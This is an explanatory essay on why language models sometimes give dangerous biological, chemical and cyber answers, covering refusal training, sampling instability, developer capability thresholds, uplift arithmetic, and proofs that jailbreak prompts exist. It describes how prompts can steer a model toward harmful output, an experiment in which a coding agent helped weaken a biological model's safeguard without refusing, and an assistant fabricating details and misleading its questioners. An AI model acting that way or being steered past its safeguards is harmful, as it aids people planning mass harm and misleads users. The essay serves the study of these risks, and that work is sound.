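# Why language models sometimes give dangerous technical answers, and why this is hard to predict

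## How a model comes to give a dangerous answer, and the argument from opacity

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which answer a user's question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models learn from text that contains a great deal of science, so they can explain how a vaccine works or why an experiment failed. Some of that science is dual use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as well as beneficial ones, and a small part of it is relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Developers train their models to decline requests for help with such weapons. The models usually decline, but they sometimes answer, and developers have struggled to predict when.

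### From training text to an answer

Nearly everything a model can do starts in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The network goes through a vast body of text and guesses each next token. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to make the right token more likely. Developers choose the text but not which facts the model retains from it. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that models pick up virology and genetic engineering techniques, along with everything else, from material that includes scientific papers, books and online discussions. An engineer who inspects the finished model finds matrices of numbers with no index of the subjects they cover.

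A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given, including dangerous text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Refusal training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the company's traditional method, which treats every request as either safe or unsafe and trains the model to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. They call the method brittle because it teaches the model when to refuse but much less about what an unsafe answer would contain. The model's response therefore depends heavily on how the request looks.

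For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from judging the safety of the request to judging the safety of the answer. During training, each answer received a reward *r = h × s*, where *h* scores its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this change made answers to dual-use questions safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. Both methods use rewards and examples to make some kinds of answer more likely than others, but neither installs a rule that the software enforces.

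The odds are literal. At each step the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)*

The sum runs over all tokens *j*. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The network then computes new scores for the next position. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

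A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. If a token that opens a refusal has a probability of 98 percent, about one answer in fifty will open some other way, and because each token influences the ones after it, a different opening can lead to a different answer. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how much chance enters. If we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative, the odds in favour of the refusal are 49 to 1 at *T* = 1, and halving *T* squares them, to 2,401 to 1. Raising *T* brings the probabilities closer together. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) at a high temperature and found that the models kept about 92 percent of their usual refusals on average.

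Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can sometimes get different replies. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, so the size of a batch depends on other people's traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the software picks.

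Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how all this affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, running each request twenty times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one kind of response. That range probably overstates the instability for questions about weapons, because requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and requests containing blunt words such as "bomb" got slightly steadier responses than the rest. Some of the variation also came from the judging, since two judge models agreed on only 89 percent of the labels. The four models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence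 that a model will refuse the same request next time.

### Three routes to a dangerous answer

The simplest case is an open request, one whose wording states or strongly implies a harmful purpose. Refusal training directly targets these requests. When a model answers one anyway, the cause may be an unlucky random sample of the kind Larsen counted, or a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse.

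Dual-use questions are harder, because they look legitimate and usually are. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics, both sent to o3, an OpenAI model that had gone through refusal training. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded somewhat more suspicious.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, looked for the same thing beyond that one pair of prompts, in 20 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each built around a single task, in domains ranging from harassment and fraud to hazardous substances, and worded the dual-use question in each set five ways. On average, all five wordings drew safe answers in 53 percent of the sets and unsafe answers in 21 percent. In 25 percent, the outcome depended on the wording. Even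 a general answer can point to a mechanism or a weak spot. Of the high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic, 58 percent counted as unsafe, compared with 19 percent of those that first recast the question as a safer task.

These figures depend on automated graders. When Uppaal and colleagues compared the graders' harm scores with those of human raters, the gap was widest on dual-use prompts, where the humans also disagreed most with one another. So the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. The human raters' disagreement also means that people cannot easily say which answers are too harmful for a model to give.

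A model can also respond to a harmless or general question with dangerous information that nobody asked for. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts how the microbiologist David Relman found a chatbot answering questions he had not thought to ask. A filter that reads only the user's request may miss this information because it appears only in the answer.

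On any of these routes, both correct and wrong answers can be dangerous. Correct information about a weapon gives a reader who means harm an ability he lacked, while wrong information endangers people who rely on it in good faith, such as someone who asks which cleaning products are safe to combine. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example of wrong information. The researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, and it listed blunders by other AI systems and made up some of the details. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading replies and questioned the authority of the person asking.

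The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Removing chemistry from a model's training would make the model less useful to a poisoner, but might well make it worse at warning a household about dangerous chemicals. An error that endangers a careful user may also spoil a malicious user's plan. Worries about weapons almost entirely concern answers that are correct, or correct enough.

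### What nobody can read from the weights

Opacity is our inability to tell from a model's weights what information it contains, what it will output, or why it produced a given output. We can easily have one of these inabilities without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

Saying that a model "knows" something means that some input would make it reliably produce the information. There is no index of what a model knows, so testers have to ask it questions, and they can miss information that nobody has thought to ask about. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the information, because it may answer if the question is worded differently.

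Even with a complete list of what a model knows, a developer could not predict when the model will reveal it. Part of this uncertainty comes from random sampling. That part is tractable, because a developer who gives a model the same prompt a thousand times will get a good estimate of how often it answers. But the estimate does not cover prompts the developer did not try. The flips between wordings that Uppaal and colleagues found are an example of this uncertainty about untried prompts, which would remain even if the model had no randomness.

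Uppaal and colleagues used a simple test to investigate why models give unsafe answers. They took the dual-use questions that a model had answered unsafely, showed the same model each question alone, and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a restricted one or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they attributed the original failure to not detecting the risk. If it chose restriction or refusal, they attributed the failure to poor execution, meaning that the model could identify the risk but had answered anyway. Both patterns were common, in proportions that differed considerably between models, and GPT-5.4's failures were more often poor execution. Models with similar rates of unsafe answers could fail for different reasons. This matters when fixing a model, because more examples of risky questions might correct a failure to detect risk but do little for poor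 execution. However, the test only compares outputs, and how a model classifies a question need not reflect what happened inside it when it answered.

### Amodei's argument

The best-known statement of the argument from opacity is Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for more interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. His starting point is that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Ordinary software does something because a person wrote the instruction to do it. With a language model, people set the conditions for growth, but nobody designs the mechanisms that result.

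Applied to dangerous technical answers, his argument runs like this:

1. Models hold dangerous knowledge.
2. Developers cannot reliably remove that knowledge, or reliably keep a model from giving it out.
3. There are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model, and the only way to discover that one exists is to try it.
4. Therefore developers cannot exclude dangerous answers in advance.

This reconstruction is tidier than the original. Amodei's remark that developers cannot meaningfully predict certain behaviours, and so "struggle to rule them out", is about misaligned systems, which take harmful actions their creators did not intend. He turns to misuse two paragraphs later, with the word "Similarly", and says that worries about biological and cyber weapons rest on the idea that preventing models from knowing or divulging dangerous information is very difficult. "Very difficult" is a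 weaker claim than "cannot", and he cites no experiment for it. In a footnote he limits the point to models that a company runs on its own servers, and notes that people can simply strip the guardrails from open-weight models.

Opacity is the explanation offered for the second and third numbered lines, but it is not one of the four lines itself. Amodei writes that if researchers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and characterise what dangerous knowledge it has. Someone could accept all four lines and still doubt this claim. Some of the dual-use problem might remain even if researchers could read the weights perfectly, because when a question has both an honest and a harmful use, the weights contain no information about the person asking it.

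The step from the third line to the fourth also needs further assumptions. Engineers rule out many failures by testing alone when the range of conditions is small enough to cover. The conclusion follows only if the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover and nothing else, such as a proof or a second system that checks the answers, can substitute for full testing.

Amodei has a stake in this, since his company sells models and invests heavily in interpretability. He was also optimistic: he cited rapid progress in reading models' internals and said he would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. The difficulty he described remains. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a September report for the news site Axios, opens with much the same point, that guardrails are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems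 will act.

### The earlier version of 2022

Amodei had argued much of this three years earlier, in a paper he wrote with Ganguli and other Anthropic researchers. The paper starts with a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, which developers can forecast very well. Loss falls along a power law as developers increase computing power, data and the number of weights. The law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a company can estimate a larger model's loss before it pays to train one.

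Ability at a particular task may not follow that line. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The model with 13 billion weights was correct 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80 percent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than the conditions on a given day. Any single task is a small part of what the model predicts, and performance on it can change sharply while overall performance changes smoothly.

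They then argued that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until an input happens to draw them out. As an example, they had a language model predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task for which they thought nobody should use one. A model with 52 billion weights reached 63 percent accuracy, against 66 percent for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. Its racial bias was similar to that of COMPAS or worse. Nobody had set out to give the model this ability, which came with scale and was discovered because someone tested for it. They added that even with the input fixed, the output can vary in ways that are hard to foresee, and gave the invented blunders described above as one example.

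This is an early form of the third premise. They warned that developers may release a system without fully knowing how it will behave on untested inputs. Their worked examples of harm were bias, toxic language and falsehood, and the abilities they showed emerging suddenly were innocuous ones such as arithmetic. The same kind of growth has since appeared in more sensitive subjects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that within a year its models had gone from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test.

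The diagnosis also differs. In 2022 the problem was attributed to scale and open-endedness, that is, to the variety of a model's inputs and outputs. By 2025 Amodei emphasized our inability to see inside models. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. Good enough instruments for looking inside models could end the problem if its root is opacity, but they would help only somewhat if its root is variety, because there will always be new inputs.

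### What kind of evidence could test each premise

The first premise is empirical, and knowledge tests bear on it directly if testers use a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals would otherwise hide what information the model can provide. But a test score alone can't show that the information is dangerous, which depends on whether a person could do something with it that they could not do with an internet search. Anthropic therefore separates knowledge tests from trials in which people draw up plans on paper, and separates both from trials in which people work in a laboratory. A model might score very well on the knowledge tests and make no difference to what people can do in the laboratory.

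The second premise makes two empirical claims, one about removing hazardous knowledge and one about withholding it. To test removal, researchers can leave hazardous text out of pretraining or try to erase the knowledge afterwards, then check whether it is gone and whether further training brings it back. To test withholding, they can attack the safeguards and count the failures, and they can study records of what models have told real users. "Reliably" is a matter of degree, so a failure rate can't show whether the premise is true without a standard for what rate is tolerable. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, that rate may be extremely low.

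The third premise is that trying inputs is the *only* way to find a jailbreak. A single method that found the weakness in the weights before anybody had typed the input would refute this, and experiments on models' internals could produce one. If they failed to, the premise would be more plausible, but proving it would require a theoretical result about what any method of inspection can achieve.

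The conclusion is an inference, and it can be read in two ways. The strict reading is that developers cannot prove that no input will ever draw out a dangerous answer, which is a theoretical question. The looser reading is that they cannot make such an answer unlikely enough to accept. Evidence for or against this has to come from tests before release and from measurements of how well safeguards hold. Amodei's word, "struggle", fits the looser reading better.

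## What kinds of dangerous help are at issue

How rare a dangerous answer needs to be depends on what it would help someone do. Pharmacology textbooks explain how poisons act on the body, while a working design for a new pathogen might be more dangerous than anything in a library. Researchers and developers classify dangerous help by field, by what the model does for the user, and by who the user is.

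### Which weapons developers track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities. It sets formal thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger must also be new, meaning that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet these conditions. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more damage.

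OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately, as a subject it is still researching, and notes that work on them involves classified information. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category, CBRN. Neither company sets a threshold for explosives or conventional weapons. A bomb might kill dozens of people, which is far below OpenAI's cutoff, so OpenAI handles requests for help making one with the ordinary safeguards it applies to lesser harms.

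Cyber differs from the other fields because a model can produce the weapon itself, which is code. Someone planning a biological or chemical attack still needs materials and somewhere to work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. But defenders have more options in cyber. Google expects that automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the damage if a model with dangerous cyber abilities leaked, but considers defences against some CBRN threats difficult to build.

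### From finding to carrying out

Six kinds of help that a model can give with ordinary laboratory work have counterparts in weapons work. Suppose a student wants to grow a harmless bacterium. A model could find a published method, explain the reason for each step, or plan the work around her equipment. If nothing grows, it could troubleshoot by working out from her description what went wrong. It could also design a variant of the bacterium, or carry out part of the project by running software or laboratory machines.

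Help with finding information adds the least, because search engines provide it too. Help with troubleshooting can add more, because written methods leave out much of an experienced scientist's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Someone who has the instructions without this knowledge may fail and not understand why.

Tests of what a model can recite reveal little about whether it can design things or carry out a project. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three newer tests from OpenAI's November release:

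- In Bio-Probe, the model reads the background to an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public.
- EUREKA-Bench has the model develop new computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability. It scores accuracy and novelty separately.
- A test by Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in simulation, then design an assessment to check its first findings.

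These tests measure general scientific skill rather than weapons work specifically, and that skill would be just as useful to a drug company.

### Who is asking

OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant science, which might include an undergraduate, whereas most people use the word for someone with no training in it. Trained scientists need less help, and a well-resourced group can hire scientists, buy equipment and try again after a failure.

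How much a function helps depends on the user. A virologist learns nothing from an explanation of basic virology, but might save months if a model designs and ranks candidates for her to test. A novice may be unable to use the same designs. A scientific background doesn't make a user safe to help, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has blocked scientists over use that could support biological weapons work.

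Some developers now let their models answer more questions for some users than for others. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October to organisations it approves. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. When OpenAI did not count refusals as correct, Rosalind scored 78.3 percent and Astra 63.3 percent. Astra's extra refusals had hidden some of the knowledge in the shared weights.

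### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If someone's chance of completing a task is *p₁* with the model and *p₀* without it, the uplift is *p₁ − p₀*. For counterfactual uplift, *p₀* is the person's chance with the tools they would otherwise have used, usually the internet. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia article gives almost no uplift to someone with a web browser, though it gives a lot to someone with no other source.

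Developers don't all use the same baseline. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Both leave out the other chatbots a person could use today.

Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of success with a search engine, 3 percent with existing chatbots, and 3.5 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.5 percentage points over the search engine but only half a point over the existing chatbots. The larger figure measures the danger AI has added in total, and the smaller one measures what this release adds. A company that looked only at the smaller figure could release a series of increasingly dangerous models and report very little uplift each time. Google defines its thresholds with a fixed baseline, like the search engine here, but when it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can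 do and how well their developers protect them.

### More people, or worse weapons

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from a distinction it credits to Sandbrink (2023). AI "raises the floor" when it lets more people reach an existing danger, and "raises the ceiling" when it lets experts create a worse one. In Sandbrink's original version, language models raised the floor and specialised biological models raised the ceiling. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, between lowering the barriers to entry and increasing the potential impact.

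The expected number of successes is the number of people who try, *N*, times each person's chance of success. If a model's help raises that chance from *p₀* to *p₁*, it adds *N × (p₁ − p₀)* expected successes.

- 200 novices try, each with a 0.1 percent chance. A model doubles the chance to 0.2 percent, which adds 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 expected successes.
- 20 trained people try, each with a 2 percent chance. The model raises the chance by half, to 3 percent, which adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected successes.

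Doubling a novice's chances adds the same amount here as raising an expert's by half, though doubling sounds more alarming. Even with the model, 499 out of 500 novices fail, so a small study in which every novice failed would be weak evidence about whether this danger exists.

The two additions are equally harmful only if each success does the same harm. If the trained people use the model to make something new that kills ten times as many people, their 0.2 expected successes carry ten times the expected harm. The number of people who try can also change. If the model makes the project look feasible and another 100 novices attempt it at the new 0.2 percent success rate, that adds a further 0.2 expected successes, even though the model is no more capable.

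### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are below. Google's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Whom the model helps | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | People with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
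| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or, with the right equipment, the model makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Synthesising a known weapon |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a new weapon, with the model in place of rare experts |
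| Google: tracked capability level | Groups with low to medium resources | Attacks that could do significant but not severe harm |
| Google: critical capability level | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate known weapons from new ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its High level as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and its Critical level as introducing unprecedented ones. Google instead separates its levels by the scale of harm and has no level specifically for novel weapons.

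OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and in the April 2025 version it promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level.

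None of these definitions gives a number for uplift. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and people could reasonably disagree about whether moving a novice from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is meaningful. Google's wording comes closest to the arithmetic above because it refers to expected harm, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical and empirical data.

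In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout a project. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without replacing its specialists.

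The next month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, though it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that finding might well have put the model over the threshold.

### Where current models stand

Anthropic came to the same conclusion in its later assessments. It treated Claude Opus 5 in July, and Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the assessment depended on whether the model could replace, or meaningfully speed up, expert researchers.

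In November, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5.2 for vetted users and Fable 5.2 for everyone else. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, block most biology research tasks and pass them to the older Opus 5.

OpenAI's newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI published the safety document for both, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), OpenAI rated both models High for biological and chemical abilities and Critical for cybersecurity.

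SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology too, but was not confident that they don't. OpenAI's safety document for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, shows that the company applied the High label without definitive evidence, so that label does not always prove ability.

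A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at the Critical level.

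OpenAI has already released models at Critical, its top level, in cyber, but it still places its models one level lower in biology. Even a Critical model cannot break into everything. Infobae reports that when the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

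### Agents that run design software

The division between language models that help novices and biological models that extend what experts can do is becoming less clear. Biological models, also called biological design tools, learn from data such as protein structures or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes more recent work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, where such models helped design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked.

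These tools used to require a specialist. In 2023 GPT-4 could write instructions for using protein design software, but a person had to follow them. An agent is a language model that can run code and work through a long task step by step. Righetti and colleagues point to evidence that agents can now carry out some of these design workflows themselves. This gives novices access to tools they could not operate before and lets experts test many more designs.

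Righetti and colleagues add two less obvious kinds of dangerous help. An agent could help someone remove the safeguards from an open-weight biological model, or build a new model for a harmful purpose. They tried the first in March 2026. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to weaken a safeguard in a public biological model. This took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks to get a similar result.

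This is one attempt with no control group, and the comparison favors the agent, which could use published code that did not exist when Black did his work. The modified model improved clearly on the data used to modify it, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The team also think the modified model poses little real danger, since other public models already outperform it. Lukosiute has engineering experience, so we can't tell from this result what a complete beginner could do. But the result does show that a language model can give dangerous help without stating any dangerous facts. Most of what the agent produced was ordinary software engineering, which a safeguard that looks for hazardous biology could easily miss.

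Righetti and colleagues argue that developers' tests have the same gap. Most leading companies check whether a language model gives out dual-use information or helps people operate biological tools, but they do not appear to study systematically whether it helps people modify or build those tools. EUREKA-Bench, in OpenAI's November tests, partly covers this by measuring whether a model can develop new computational methods in biology. Developers of biological models test even less, and fewer than 2.5 percent of releases came with biosecurity tests.

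Agents could help attackers a lot if programming is what holds them back, but may help little if the obstacle is a lack of data. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, and agents might shorten such a project considerably. Data can be much harder to obtain. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today, but the protein data used to train it took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion.

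They think data may be a strong bottleneck but say they are unsure, and they expect this to vary from one biological problem to another. So they want tighter control over new datasets on dangerous pathogens. They also want mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because a design on a computer must become a physical organism before it can hurt anyone.

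## Theory: can a dangerous answer be proved impossible?

A dangerous answer can't be proved strictly impossible for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary. The sampling formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing, including correct instructions for a weapon. That chance can be extremely small. If each of the 300 tokens in a dangerous answer had a probability of one in ten, the complete answer would appear about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Theorists have therefore tried to prove the stronger claim that some input makes a dangerous answer likely, however rare it is at first.

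### A model as a mixture of two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem of this kind. They treat a model as a probability distribution *P* over text and write it as a mixture:

*P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊*

Here *P₋* is an ill-behaved part, *P₊* is a well-behaved part, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the user types anything. A model learns from many sources, some nastier than others, and its output is roughly a weighted sum of what those sources would produce, so the parts need not be separate components of the network.

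The theorem assumes that every sentence *s* has a true score *B(s)* between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The model's expected score is the average over the sentences it generates. After a prompt *s\**, the expected score *B_P(s\*)* is the average over the sentences that could come next. Safety training raises the score without a prompt, and the theorem is about how far a prompt can then lower it.

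It needs two conditions. The ill-behaved part must stay bad, with an expected score no higher than some negative number *γ* whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable. If the ill-behaved part has written any number of sentences, its next one must on average carry more than *β* nats of evidence that it came from *P₋* and not *P₊*. (A nat is a unit of evidence, and one nat multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72.)

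Under these conditions, for any *ε* above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below *γ + ε*. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

*(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)*

The mechanism is Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues like its ill-behaved part are the starting odds multiplied by the evidence:

*α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)*

Suppose the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in a million and each sentence of context adds 0.5 nats of evidence for it. Each sentence then multiplies its odds by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and 13.8 / 0.5 = 27.6, so 28 sentences bring the odds to roughly even.

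| Sentences of context | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 40 | 99.8% |

The necessary prompt length grows only logarithmically as the ill-behaved part becomes rarer. Training that made that part a thousand times rarer would add only 14 sentences to the prompt. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add about nine. A developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, and the model's refusals during it, count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so they lengthen the necessary prompt, but such a prompt still exists.

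The figure of 0.5 nats is only an illustration. Wolf and colleagues estimated the real quantities for Llama models, using behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They got 5 to 20 nats per sentence, and a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. For agreeableness in Llama 2, the theory predicted that about three sentences would be enough, close to what they observed. They also found that *β* was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the one that had only been pretrained. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

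### How much the theorem covers

The theorem proves that such prompts exist, but it doesn't by itself give a practical way to find them. The proof constructs them by sampling text from the ill-behaved part, *P₋*, and a further theorem shows that most samples work if they are long enough. But nobody can sample from *P₋* alone in a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. This worked, so the result has some practical relevance, at least for people who can make a good enough copy.

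The theorem depends on the mixture assumption, without which the common summary, "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be brought out by some prompt", is too strong. For example, if a model generates a harmful sentence 1 percent of the time, whatever text came before, no prompt can raise that probability. Such a model cannot be a mixture of the required kind, because a run of harmful sentences becomes rarer with every sentence and no fixed weight *α* can account for that. Real models depend heavily on context, so they resemble Wolf's mixture much more than they resemble this model. Whether training could move them away from the mixture is an open question.

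Dangerous technical answers raise another difficulty, because useful help with a weapon has to be correct over many steps. The scores apply to one sentence at a time, and the experiments tested attitudes, which a model can express in a sentence. A prompt might stop a model from refusing and still produce confident-sounding nonsense if the model never learned the material. If training could remove the knowledge, the weight of *correct* dangerous answers would be zero and the theorem would not apply to them.

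Unlimited input matters less than the absence of an outside filter. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, but a limit of 28 sentences, about a page of text, would stop people from using the model to read a document. A filter can return nothing, whereas picking the best of 100 answers always returns one, even when all 100 are bad.

### Why a model imitates the harmful parts of its training text

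Wolf's theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part exists. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) try to show where it comes from. They split each prompt into a concept (the subject matter) and a query (the wording around it). They compare the distribution of a model's answers with an ideal distribution that pretraining teaches it to imitate. The error is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

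Their first theorem limits the error on harmful prompts:

*error on harmful prompts ≤ (error on the training text + ϱ) / share of harmful prompts*

The extra term *ϱ* shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The inequality holds on average over the models that training might produce, and with high probability over the choice of training text. It implies that a model that imitates its whole training text very well can't be very bad at imitating a sizeable part of it. Suppose the terms in brackets add up to 0.001. If 1 percent of the prompts in the training text are harmful, the error on them is at most 0.1, so the model has learned to imitate the harmful answers closely.

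Su and colleagues acknowledge that that part must not be too small. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same calculation gives a limit of 10, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1. Insults and scams are probably common enough online, but specialised knowledge about weapons may well not be. For that knowledge, testing a model directly gives much better evidence than this theorem.

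Their second theorem, which they title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns models after safety training. For a given harmful concept, they call a model jailbroken if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some small threshold *p*, so an attacker would need about *1/p* attempts to get one. The attacker can reword the query but not change the concept, and can shift the model's probabilities by at most a distance *ε*. The chance that a jailbreak exists within this reach is at least

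*1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a))*

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with the attacker's reach and with the ratio of harmful to safe answers. The factor *γₛ*, unrelated to Wolf's *γ*, measures how densely training has packed models into the region the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread.

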